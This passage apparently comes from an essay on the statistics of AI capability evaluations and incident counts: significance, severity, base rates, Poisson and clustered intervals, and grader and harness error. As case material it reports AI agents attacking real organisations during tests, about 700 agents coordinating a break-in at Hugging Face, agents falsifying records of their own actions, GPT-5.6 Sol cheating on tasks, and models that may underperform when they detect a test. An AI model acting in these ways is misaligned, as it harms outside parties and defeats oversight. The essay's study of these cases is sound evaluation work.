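The data don't show that the models had no effect, which would mean a ratio of exactly 1 between the two success rates. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

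The trial had little power because so few novices succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, which would have given about 90% power with 75 people per group. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it would probably have missed a doubling.

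Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with AI assistance succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). That group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. In that model, AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. This result deserves less weight than the planned analysis because the researchers chose the model after seeing the low success rates, but it makes a confident belief in no effect hard to justify.

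Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for such cases. The researcher first states how large an effect would have to be to matter, takes "the effect is at least that large" as the null hypothesis, and claims safety only if the test rejects it. Their example of an effect that matters is a fivefold increase in performance. The interval in Hong's trial ends at 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold increase for these participants, tasks and mid-2025 models, but not a twofold one. The trial therefore supports a claim of limited uplift only for readers who would not worry about a doubling. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

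### Would the evaluator have noticed?

A weak test that finds no danger is a poor basis for believing that a model is safe. On "tracking" theories of knowledge, a person knows something only if their belief is sensitive, meaning that they would not have held it had it been false. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson, in *Evidence in Classical Statistics*, point out that power is the statistical counterpart of sensitivity. If someone believes a model is safe because a test did not find it dangerous, their belief is only as sensitive as the test was powerful. With ten runs, a threshold of 50% and a true rate of 70%, they would still have believed the model was safe 85% of the time.

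Evaluators can guard against false belief in safety by taking as their null hypothesis that the model is at or above the danger threshold. If they believe the model is below the threshold only after rejecting that hypothesis at the 5% level, a model that is at or above it has at most a 5% chance of being misjudged as below it, however few runs there are. A small evaluation will then usually leave them with no belief that the model is safe, rather than with one they would probably have formed even if the model were dangerous. This is an epistemic reason to presume danger, separate from the harm that errors could cause.

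Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson also show that high power doesn't guarantee good evidence. In one example, an urn of type R holds 1 ruby, 98 scarlet and 1 black ball, and an urn of type B holds 1 ruby and 99 black balls. A test draws one ball and rejects "type R" if it is black. The test has 99% power because 99 of the 100 balls in a type B urn are black. But if the ball is ruby, the test accepts "type R" even though a ruby is equally likely from either urn. A 299-run evaluation has the same problem if a network fault ends every run in the first minute. The planned test had high power against a success rate of 1%, but the runs would have failed whatever the model could do.

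High power isn't necessary for strong evidence either. Suppose instead that about half the balls in each type are black, and only type R contains a ruby ball. The test now has a power of only 51%, but drawing the ruby ball rules out type B. Similarly, a single genuine takeover in a badly underpowered evaluation proves that the model can complete one.

Deborah Mayo's idea of severity, which Mayo sets out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), adapts power to the data actually observed. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would probably have produced a less favourable result had the claim been false. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the severity of "the rate is below 50%" is the probability of more than 3 successes if the claim is only just false, with a rate of 50%. Here are some other claims about the same ten runs:

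| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 60% | 0.95 |
| The rate is below 50% | 0.83 |
| The rate is below 40% | 0.62 |
| The rate is above 5% | 0.99 |
| The rate is above 10% | 0.93 |
| The rate is above 20% | 0.68 |

In this simple case each severity is 1 minus the p-value of the matching test, so the arithmetic is not new. The advantage is that we can grade a range of claims instead of reaching one verdict. For example, the ten runs are a very good test of the claim "above 5%" but a bad test of "below 40%".

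Mayo also uses severity to judge how evaluators got their data. Her minimal requirement is that data are not evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to produce data that agreed with it, whether or not the claim was true. She cites cancer trials at Duke University that relied on a model for predicting patients' responses to chemotherapy. The model's developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping those that fitted best. By the same requirement, if evaluators stopped every run of "The Last Ones" at 10 million tokens, too few for any model that AISI tested to finish, even 299 failures would not be evidence that the model could not finish with a larger budget.

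### The base-rate objection

Severity and significance levels describe how a test behaves if a hypothesis is true or false. They do not give the probability that it is true, and critics say that this makes them misleading. Dethier (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, examines the standard example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it errs 5% of the time in both directions. Someone picked at random tests positive. Their probability of having the disease is

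(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

The philosopher Colin Howson argued that under classical testing we should nonetheless reject "no disease", because a positive result is improbable without the disease. If he is right, following classical testing here means believing something that is almost certainly false.

Dethier finds that this misreads the theory. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all intended tests for cases with no trustworthy prior probability. They would use Bayes's theorem when there is a known frequency and a random draw, as with the patient. The same goes for the 1,000 models with known success rates, the example used earlier against confidence intervals. A new frontier model differs because nobody drew it at random from a population with a known share of dangerous models.

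Peter Achinstein makes a subtler version of the objection. Even if classical statistics commits no fallacy, he thinks a good reason to believe a hypothesis requires a high probability that it is true, and error rates don't supply that probability. Dethier replies that this premise needs an argument. Many philosophers hold that we want knowledge, that knowledge requires beliefs that track the truth, and that error probabilities measure tracking. Dethier gives the example of a man who throws away his lottery ticket if more than 10,000 tickets have been sold. The man's belief that he has lost is almost certainly true, but it doesn't track the truth, because he would have believed the same if he had won.

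A developer who cleared every new model because 99% of past models were harmless would be in the same position. The developer would be right 99% of the time if the mix of models stayed the same, but would miss every dangerous one. This is a strong reason to care about error rates in safety work. Probabilities still matter, though, because a developer deciding about one model has to judge how likely it is to be dangerous.

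Mayo has also used base rates to argue against Bayesians. Suppose a student passes an accurate test of readiness for college but comes from a town where only one person in 1,000 is ready. A Bayesian who took the town's rate as the prior would still think the student almost certainly unready. Dethier considers this argument indecisive because it will impress people who see statistics as a set of tools for different jobs, but committed Bayesians will answer that a bad prior gives a bad conclusion. For AI models, the example is most useful as a warning that a prior drawn from older, weaker models could outweigh good evidence about a new one.

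### Should the cost of errors set the standard?

Nothing in the mathematics requires a significance level of 5%. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that choosing such a standard depends on value judgments. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Applied to capability thresholds, this argument from inductive risk suggests that a developer should need stronger evidence to clear a model that might help cause mass casualties than one that might write spam.

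Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who bear the consequences. The same hypothesis may matter for many decisions, and a mistake may be worse in some than in others. For example, evidence that justifies giving a vaccine to animals may not justify giving it to children. On this view, an evaluator would report that a reader who began with equal credence in every rate would now have a credence of 0.11 that Mythos Preview's rate is above 50%. A developer with that credence should add safeguards if missing a dangerous model would be more than about eight times as bad as restricting a harmless one, because 0.89/0.11 is about 8.

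Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.11 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.11, and so had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that the consequences of error also matter earlier, when scientists classify ambiguous data. Her main example was cancer research in which pathologists disagreed about whether the same rat liver slides showed tumours.

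Evaluators of AI models face similar choices. Suppose that one of the seven failed runs on "The Last Ones" had come within a step of full takeover when the token budget ran out. If the testers call it a failure, the result is 3 of 10, and the p-value against a rate of 10% or less is 0.07. If they call it a success, the result is 4 of 10 and the p-value drops to 0.013, enough to establish a rate above 10%. Jeffrey's division of labour works when a developer makes the final decision, because it can combine a published interval or credence with its own judgment of the consequences. But the testers must still decide how to score that run, so evaluators should fix and publish their rule for borderline cases before testing begins.

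## Why do incident counts need different treatment?

In this field, an incident is an event in which an AI agent does something potentially harmful that nobody authorised, such as attacking a real company's systems during a test. Several organisations published incident counts in 2026. A count has to be a whole number, so a reader can give substantial credence to one exact value, sometimes enough to believe it. But people often use a count to judge the rate at which incidents will happen.

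AISI published such a count in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. Its staff ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

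The 122 runs are over, so a perfect review of the transcripts would show exactly how many involved unsanctioned actions. Even that review could only estimate the rate of such runs if AISI repeated the exercise many times. The arguments against believing an exact success rate apply to this rate but not to the count.

### Believing an exact total

Reviewers may have missed some of the affected runs. Let N be the true number of affected runs, k the number that reviewers find, and d the probability that they find any given one. If they find each one independently and raise no false alarms, the probability of finding k is

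C(N, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. A reader with a flat prior, who began with equal credence in every possible total, should then have this credence in a total of N:

C(N, k) × dᵏ⁺¹ × (1 − d)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The extra factor of d makes the credences sum to 1. For k = 10 and d = 0.95, the credence that the total is exactly 10 is 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. It is 0.31 for a total of 11 and 0.09 for 12. The reader can believe that the total is between 10 and 12, but has little more reason to believe that it is 10 than that it isn't. Better detection changes this:

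| Chance of finding each affected run | Credence that the total is exactly 10 | Credence that it is 10, 11 or 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |

The prior matters less here than it did for a rate of exactly zero. A reader who expected about ten affected runs before the review, with the usual random spread around that number, would have a credence of 0.61 that there were exactly ten when d is 0.95, instead of 0.57.

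The chance of detection matters much more, and the evaluator has to estimate it, for example by planting invented incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find. To show at the 95% confidence level that reviewers miss fewer than 0.5% of incidents, the evaluator would need them to find all of 598 planted ones. Even then, real incidents might be harder to spot than invented ones. Belief in an exact total therefore depends on a detection rate that evaluators can only estimate, although a lower limit on that rate is enough.

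Belief in an exact total is also easiest to justify when the total is small, because each incident found is evidence that there were others the reviewers may have missed. If they find none, the credence that there were none is d. With d at 0.995, finding 100 incidents leaves a credence of only 0.60 that the total is exactly 100.

### From a count to a rate

To estimate a rate, an evaluator also needs the exposure, the amount of opportunity over which someone made the count, such as a number of runs or agent-hours. The standard model assumes very many opportunities, each with a tiny chance of an incident, and incidents that don't affect one another. If the expected number of incidents over the whole exposure is μ, the probability of exactly k is

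μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so a typical count misses the expected number by about √μ.

Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares many interval methods and recommends one proposed by Garwood. It works like the Clopper-Pearson method for success rates. For three incidents, the upper limit is an expected count of 8.77, because three or fewer would then occur only 2.5% of the time:

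e^(−8.77) × (1 + 8.77 + 8.77²/2 + 8.77³/6) ≈ 0.025

The lower limit, found in the same way from the other end, is 0.62. Here are the intervals for several counts:

| Incidents counted | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. If these were independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number per 100,000 runs is about 0.4 to 6.2. The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, even though the count itself is not in dispute.

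When there are no incidents, only the upper limit on the rate is of interest. If incidents occur at a rate λ, the probability of none during an exposure T is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when λT is about 3. The upper 95% bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T, the same rule as for a model that fails every run. (The table gives 3.7 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) A developer whose agents work for 10,000 hours without an incident can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 incidents per 10,000 hours. If the monitoring was good, the developer may also be able to believe that no incidents occurred in those hours, but not that the rate is zero.

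Imperfect detection affects a rate much less than an exact total. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ and reviewers find each one with probability d, the number found follows a Poisson distribution with mean dμ. The evaluator can therefore divide both limits of the interval for dμ by d to get one for μ. With three incidents found and 95% detection, the interval barely changes, from 0.6–8.8 to 0.7–9.2. If reviewers find only half of all incidents, the interval becomes 1.2–17.5, and the 3/T bound for zero incidents doubles.

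False alarms need a different correction. Physicists who count rare events against a known background subtract the expected background from the count. If an automated scanner raises two false alarms on average and flags three cases that nobody checks, this gives an interval for real incidents of −1.4 to 6.8. Porter accepts negative values because he wants an interval to describe the measurement, and a low count may reflect an unusually small background. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, want an interval to represent evidence about the unknown quantity, and they object that cutting off the negative part misstates the accuracy of the estimate. Incident reviewers can usually avoid this problem by reading the flagged transcripts, whereas physicists can't check which of their events are background.

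Porter thinks these intervals only describe the data. On his view, reporting an interval from 0.6 to 8.8 is another way of reporting three events, and a statement about the true rate requires a degree of belief. Cousins, commenting on a draft, replied that frequentist methods can also be used to draw inferences. I think Porter is right that every report should include the count, since readers can rebuild any interval from the count and the exposure. But his view doesn't rule out the reliabilist's case for believing that the rate lies in the interval.

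### Why exact intervals cover too much

Like the Clopper-Pearson method, Garwood's uses exact probabilities, and its coverage is usually above 95% because counts come in whole numbers.

Suppose the expected count is 1. The intervals for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 contain 1, but the interval for 4 starts at 1.09. Counts of 3 or fewer occur 98.1% of the time, which is the method's coverage. If the interval for 3 also excluded 1, coverage would be only 92.0%. No set of counts from zero upwards has a probability of exactly 95%, so a method that guarantees at least 95% coverage has 98.1% here.

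Evans and Zheng give a smaller example with three possible outcomes and three possible values of the unknown quantity. They apply a well-known method from particle physics, aiming for 50% coverage. For one of the values, the best single outcome has a probability of only 5/12, so the method adds the next outcome, which raises coverage to 11/12. For the other two values, coverage is 8/12. The method therefore covers the true value at least two thirds of the time, although its stated level is 50%.

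Coverage exceeds 95% by the most when incidents are rare. Garwood's method allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but if the expected count is below 3.7, even an observed count of zero gives an interval that contains it. Only counts that are too high can then cause errors, so coverage is at least 97.5%. When the expected count is large, each possible count has a small probability, and coverage is close to 95%.

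Statisticians can get exactly 95% coverage by adding a random number to the count before computing the interval. Porter advises against this because it adds nothing of value to the description. It would also lead two evaluators with the same three incidents to publish different intervals. With or without the random number, coverage of at least 95% is guaranteed only if the count follows a Poisson distribution.

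### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI's 19 actions did not follow one. The Poisson interval for a count of 19 runs from 11.4 to 29.7, but it assumes that one unsanctioned action makes another no more likely. If that were so, the 19 actions would have been scattered over the 122 runs, and the expected number of runs with at least one would be

122 × (1 − e^(−19/122)) ≈ 18

AISI found the 19 actions in only 10 runs. Random scattering would put them in 10 or fewer runs less than once in a million times. The actions also clustered within a single model's runs, so differences between models don't fully explain the pattern. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. Random scattering would put 17 actions in about 14 of those 43 runs, and in 9 or fewer only about once in 3,000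 times.

AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Once an agent starts attacking an outside target, it will probably take several steps, so the later steps add little information about how often agents start such attacks.

Clustering makes the total less predictable. If affected runs arise independently and run i contributes mᵢ actions, a simple estimate of the variance of the total is Σmᵢ². When every affected run contributes one action, this equals the count, as in the Poisson model, so 19 separate actions would give a standard deviation of √19, or 4.4. If the 19 actions were spread as evenly as possible over ten runs (two in each of nine runs and one in the tenth), the standard deviation would be √37, or 6.1, and a correct interval would be about 40% wider than the Poisson one. If one run had nine actions, another had two and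 the other eight had one each, the standard deviation would be 9.6, more than double the Poisson figure.

The simplest fix is to count affected runs instead of actions, so a run with nine actions counts once. Ten affected runs out of 122 is 8.2%, and Wilson's method gives a 95% interval from 4.5% to 14.4%.

But the runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. AISI also stopped all the runs once its security team noticed unusual traffic. Stopping because of an incident tends to raise the estimated rate, since the exposure ends just after one has occurred. The interval from 4.5% to 14.4% is better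 than one based on 19 actions, but for these reasons it is probably still too narrow.

### Can different models share one rate?

The 8.2% also combines seven models, and their results differ widely:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
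| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled figure lies below the whole interval for Mythos 5. Fisher's exact test of Mythos 5 against the other six models combined gives a p-value of about 0.0003. This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the runs influenced one another and the comparison was chosen only after the results were in.

Anthropic later restarted models from a fixed point in the transcript of the most serious run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This makes it hard to argue that the models have the same incident rate and Mythos 5 was just unlucky. But the 83% is not itself an incident rate, because the replays don't show how often a model would reach that point by itself.

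If the models' rates differ, the pooled 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. At the observed rates, 122 runs of Mythos 5 would have produced about 25 affected runs, while 122 runs of the other six models, in their original proportions, would have produced one or two. The pooled rate is suitable for someone who expects the same mix of models under the same conditions, such as an institute planning to repeat the exercise. The total of ten affected runs is exact whichever models produced them. For a question about a particular model, that model's row is the relevant one, though its interval is wider.

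### What counts as one incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and had meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in the break-in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

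This was one incident if we count attacks, or 700 if we count the agents that took part. Treated as a Poisson count, 700 gives an interval of about 649 to 754, which seems to fix the rate to within 8%. A count of one gives 0.03 to 5.6, with an upper limit over 200 times the lower. The interval for 700 is badly misleading because the agents did not decide independently. Of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. If the first few agents had failed to find a way in, the count might have been close to zero.

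The denominator is just as uncertain. About 58% of the agents on the message board, which had already found the others, took part in the attack. The share falls to a few per cent at most if the denominator is all the agents launched, many of which never had the chance to join.

The right unit depends on what the reader wants to predict. A company estimating how often it might suffer such an attack should count attacks, because Hugging Face suffered a single attack. A developer who needs to know how many transcripts a monitoring system would have had to flag should count agents. Either count can be reasonable if exposure is measured in matching units and the interval allows for dependence among the events counted.

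Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same organisation. Grouping those four avoids treating one recurring mistake as four independent events. But the three incidents also had a common cause, a misconfiguration that left internet access open in test environments from one outside partner. A reader interested in misconfigured test environments might count one failure, and the Poisson interval for three independent events would then be too narrow.

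To believe an exact total, readers also need to know the rule for deciding which actions count as incidents. According to OpenAI's description of the AISI exercise, AISI authorised its agents to attack only the simulated networks, but did not tell them explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI counted actions that crossed the boundary it had intended. A reviewer who counted only breaches of explicit instructions might get a different total from the same transcripts. The intervals in this section do not account for that difference, because it does not come from sampling.

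### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Anthropic first reported three incidents in the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Within six weeks, in September, it disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. The original count may still be correct for the runs reviewed, but a reader who took it to mean that the company's models had caused only three such incidents was wrong, because the review did not cover all the relevant runs.

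Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is some evidence of good detection, but a sample this small rules out only detection rates below about 47% at the 95% level. With a flat prior on the total number of incidents, the credence that there were exactly four would be about 0.77 if the search detects 95% of incidents, but only 0.02 if it detects 47%. The searchers already knew about these four, which may have made them easier to find than new ones.

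The larger search also shows why exposure must be counted carefully. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is less than 1 per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which an incident of this kind was unlikely or impossible, including many from evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, not because the models became safer between July and September. It made sense to search those transcripts, but they should not be counted in the denominator of a rate for cyber evaluations.

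In October Anthropic reported further cases from its transcript reviews. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic's agents had tried to break into or meddle with US government sites at the federal, state and local levels. The September result covered only incidents at least as severe as the first four, and a lower severity cutoff raises the total, so these cases need not contradict it.

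Late discovery distorts trends as well as totals. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Suppose incidents happen at a constant rate and the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three months. Investigators would so far have found about 97% of the incidents from nine to twelve months ago, but only 37% of those from the last three months. A chart of known incidents by date of occurrence would then show a decline even though the rate was constant.

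A chart by date of disclosure can err in the other direction. Anthropic began its review in July because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. The run of disclosures from July to October 2026 partly reflects that developers had started looking, so it does not measure how much faster incidents were happening.

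Public collections of incidents have the same weakness and usually don't report exposure. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that METR updates as it finds new cases, includes 25 cases in which an agent both knowingly exceeded its intended scope and took steps to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Nobody knows how many hours of agent activity produced them, so they don't give a rate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting to AI incident databases is voluntary, and that the entries usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, which investigators would need to establish the cause.

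The calculations above also assume that reviewers are equally likely to find every incident, which is false when agents hide what they do. In the Hugging Face case, METR's automated search found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, about 7% of those it examined. METR also found several cases that the search had missed, and could not rule out larger falsifications designed to be harder to detect, so 96 is a minimum. Planted incidents would not help much in estimating how many more there were, unless the evaluators could hide them as well as the agents did.

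## Which uncertainties does a reported interval leave out?

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate that METR (2026) reported depends on how the evaluator scores such attempts:

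| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The second and third estimates both lie outside the first interval. That interval accounts for chance in METR's choice of tasks and in the model's attempts at them, but not for uncertainty about the scoring rule. With far more tasks and attempts, METR would have had narrower intervals around three different values. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

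### Eight sources of variation

A standard interval comes from the spread of the scores that the evaluator collected, so it can include only what varied while they were collecting them. Here are the main reasons why a score might have come out differently:

| Source of variation | Does more data shrink it? | Does a standard interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in repeated runs | Yes, more runs | Yes |
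| Choice of questions | Yes, more questions | Only if the evaluator treats the questions as the sample |
| Related questions | Yes, more groups of questions | Only with a clustered formula |
| Grader error | Random slips only | Random slips only |
| Test harness (the software that connects the model to the task) | No, unless the evaluator tries other harnesses | No |
| Elicitation | No, it takes better prompts, tools or budgets | No |
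| Contamination (test material in the training data) | No, it takes unpublished questions | No |
| A model that behaves differently when it detects a test | No, if it detects the new tests too | No |

Chance can greatly affect whether a model answers the same question correctly on a given run. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that when a model got questions wrong on a single attempt, its long-run accuracy on each question ranged from 0 to 1.

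Evaluators sometimes try to remove this luck by lowering the model's temperature, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right on them are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. This removes the luck but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one attempt per question at the normal temperature, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75%.

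### Questions that come in groups

Many test sets contain related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so each extra question on it adds less information than a question on a new passage. Miller's 2024 paper brought a correction for this from the social sciences into model evaluation. If SE is the ordinary standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the overall score), the clustered version is

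SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score on question i in group c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of questions. The triple sum adds up, for every pair of questions in the same group, the product of their scores' differences from the average. The product is positive if both scores are above average or both are below it, so the sum grows when scores within a group tend to be high or low together.

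Suppose an evaluator builds ten simulated networks with four tasks on each. A model solves all four tasks on five networks and none on the other five, so it scores 50%. The ordinary standard error, which treats the 40 tasks as independent, is about 8 percentage points and gives a 95% interval from 34% to 66%. The clustered standard error also accounts for the correlation between tasks on the same network. Each network has 12 ordered pairs of tasks, and each pair contributes the product of the two tasks' deviations from the mean score, which is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 here, so the ten networks together contribute 30. Dividing 30 by 40², adding the square of the ordinary standard error and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of about 16 points, which widens the interval to 19% to 81%. Ten independent tasks with the same score would have given the same interval, because the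 four results on each network were identical.

Real test sets fall between the two extremes. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

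### Two models on the same questions

An evaluator who compares two models can often get a narrower interval from the same data. The simple method combines the two standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which treats the models' scores as unrelated. But if both models answered the same questions, they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and then computing the standard error of those differences:

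SE_paired = √( Var(s_A − s_B) / n )

Suppose that out of 100 questions, both models solve 40, only A solves 15, only B solves 5 and neither solves the other 40. A leads by 55% to 45%. The simple method gives a standard error of 7 points and an interval for A's lead from −4 to +24 points, which includes zero. The paired method uses the difference between the models on each question, which is zero for the 80 questions where they agree. The standard error falls to 4.4 points and the interval runs from +1 to +19 points, so the evaluator can conclude that A does better on questions like these. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to the differences.

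A reader who has only the two published percentages can't do this calculation. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired standard error, or at least the correlation r between the two models' scores, from which anyone can recover it:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

Both of Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, so Bowyer and colleagues later proposed replacements for small test sets. NIST's staff modelled the variation between questions explicitly. A 2026 survey, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but evaluators have adopted them unevenly.

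### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model handles several layers of variation at once. In AISI's HiBayES, a framework that Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025, an evaluator can describe runs within tasks and tasks within domains, such as cyber attacks or biology. A simple version sets

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + g + u

where p is the success rate on one task, a is the model's overall level, g is a shift shared by all tasks in the domain and u is a shift for that task alone. The logarithm lets the shifts take any size while p stays between 0 and 1. The model assumes that the domain shifts follow one bell curve and the task shifts another, and it estimates the widths of both curves from the data. The Bayesian method then gives a credible interval for any quantity in the model, such as the success rate on a new task from a known domain.

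These models also let domains borrow information from one another, which is useful when each has fewer than about 20 data points. The estimate for a domain becomes roughly a weighted average of its own score and the overall score, with a weight on its own score of

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

where τ is the typical spread of true rates between domains and v is the sampling variance of this domain's score. Suppose the overall rate is 30%, τ is 10 points, and a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs in one domain. The sampling variance is about 210 squared points, so w is 100/310, or 0.32, and the estimate for the domain is about 40%. After 60 successes in 100 runs, w would be 0.83 and the estimate 55%.

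Pooling scores across domains reduces the average error, but it could hide a dangerous exception. If a model is unusually good at one kind of attack for a reason that does not apply elsewhere, pooling pulls its score for that attack towards the average and understates the danger until there are enough runs to outweigh the pull. Evaluators should therefore publish the unpooled score alongside the pooled one.

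A hierarchical model can also include a term for the harness or the grader, but estimating it requires data from more than one harness or grader. If every run used the same harness, the scores contain no information about how much a different one would have changed them, and the interval for that term depends only on the evaluator's prior. Using two harnesses helps little, because two values provide little information about the width of a bell curve.

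### Errors that more runs leave in place

Grader error can be worst when success is rare. If a grader passes a share f of the failures and fails a share m of the successes, a model with a true success rate p will on average score

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a model's true success rate is 2%, a grader that wrongly passes 3% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes produces an average score of 4.7%, more than double the true rate. More runs narrow the interval around 4.7%. To correct the score, evaluators have to estimate the grader's two error rates by having people carefully re-mark a sample of runs, and the interval should then include the uncertainty in those estimates.

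The choice of harness can also change a score. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in a test with the basic harness that the evaluator uses for every model, and 90% with its developer's own harness, which helps it keep track of earlier steps in a long task. An interval around either score would cover only chance variation under that harness.

Both scores would be correct, because they estimate different things. The 60% is fairer for comparing the model with others tested on the same harness. For a dangerous capability, the higher score would usually matter more, since an attacker can use whichever software works best.

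Weak elicitation also limits what a clean result, one with no harmful output, can show. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the evaluator's sampling as well as on the model. If a fixed list of prompts would draw harmful output from a dangerous model in 1% of runs and from an acceptable one in 0.5%, ten clean runs reduce the odds that the tested model is dangerous by only 5%. If skilled testers would succeed in 30% of runs with the dangerous model and 5% with the acceptable one, ten clean runs reduce those odds by a factor of 21. For a rare harm, better testers may therefore be more useful than a longer list of prompts.

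Even good testers may learn little from a model that can tell it is being tested. If the model chooses to underperform whenever it recognises a test, that one choice affects every run. Kaur argues that a thousand such runs can't reveal more about the model's safety than the single choice does. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but METR did not report deliberate underperformance.

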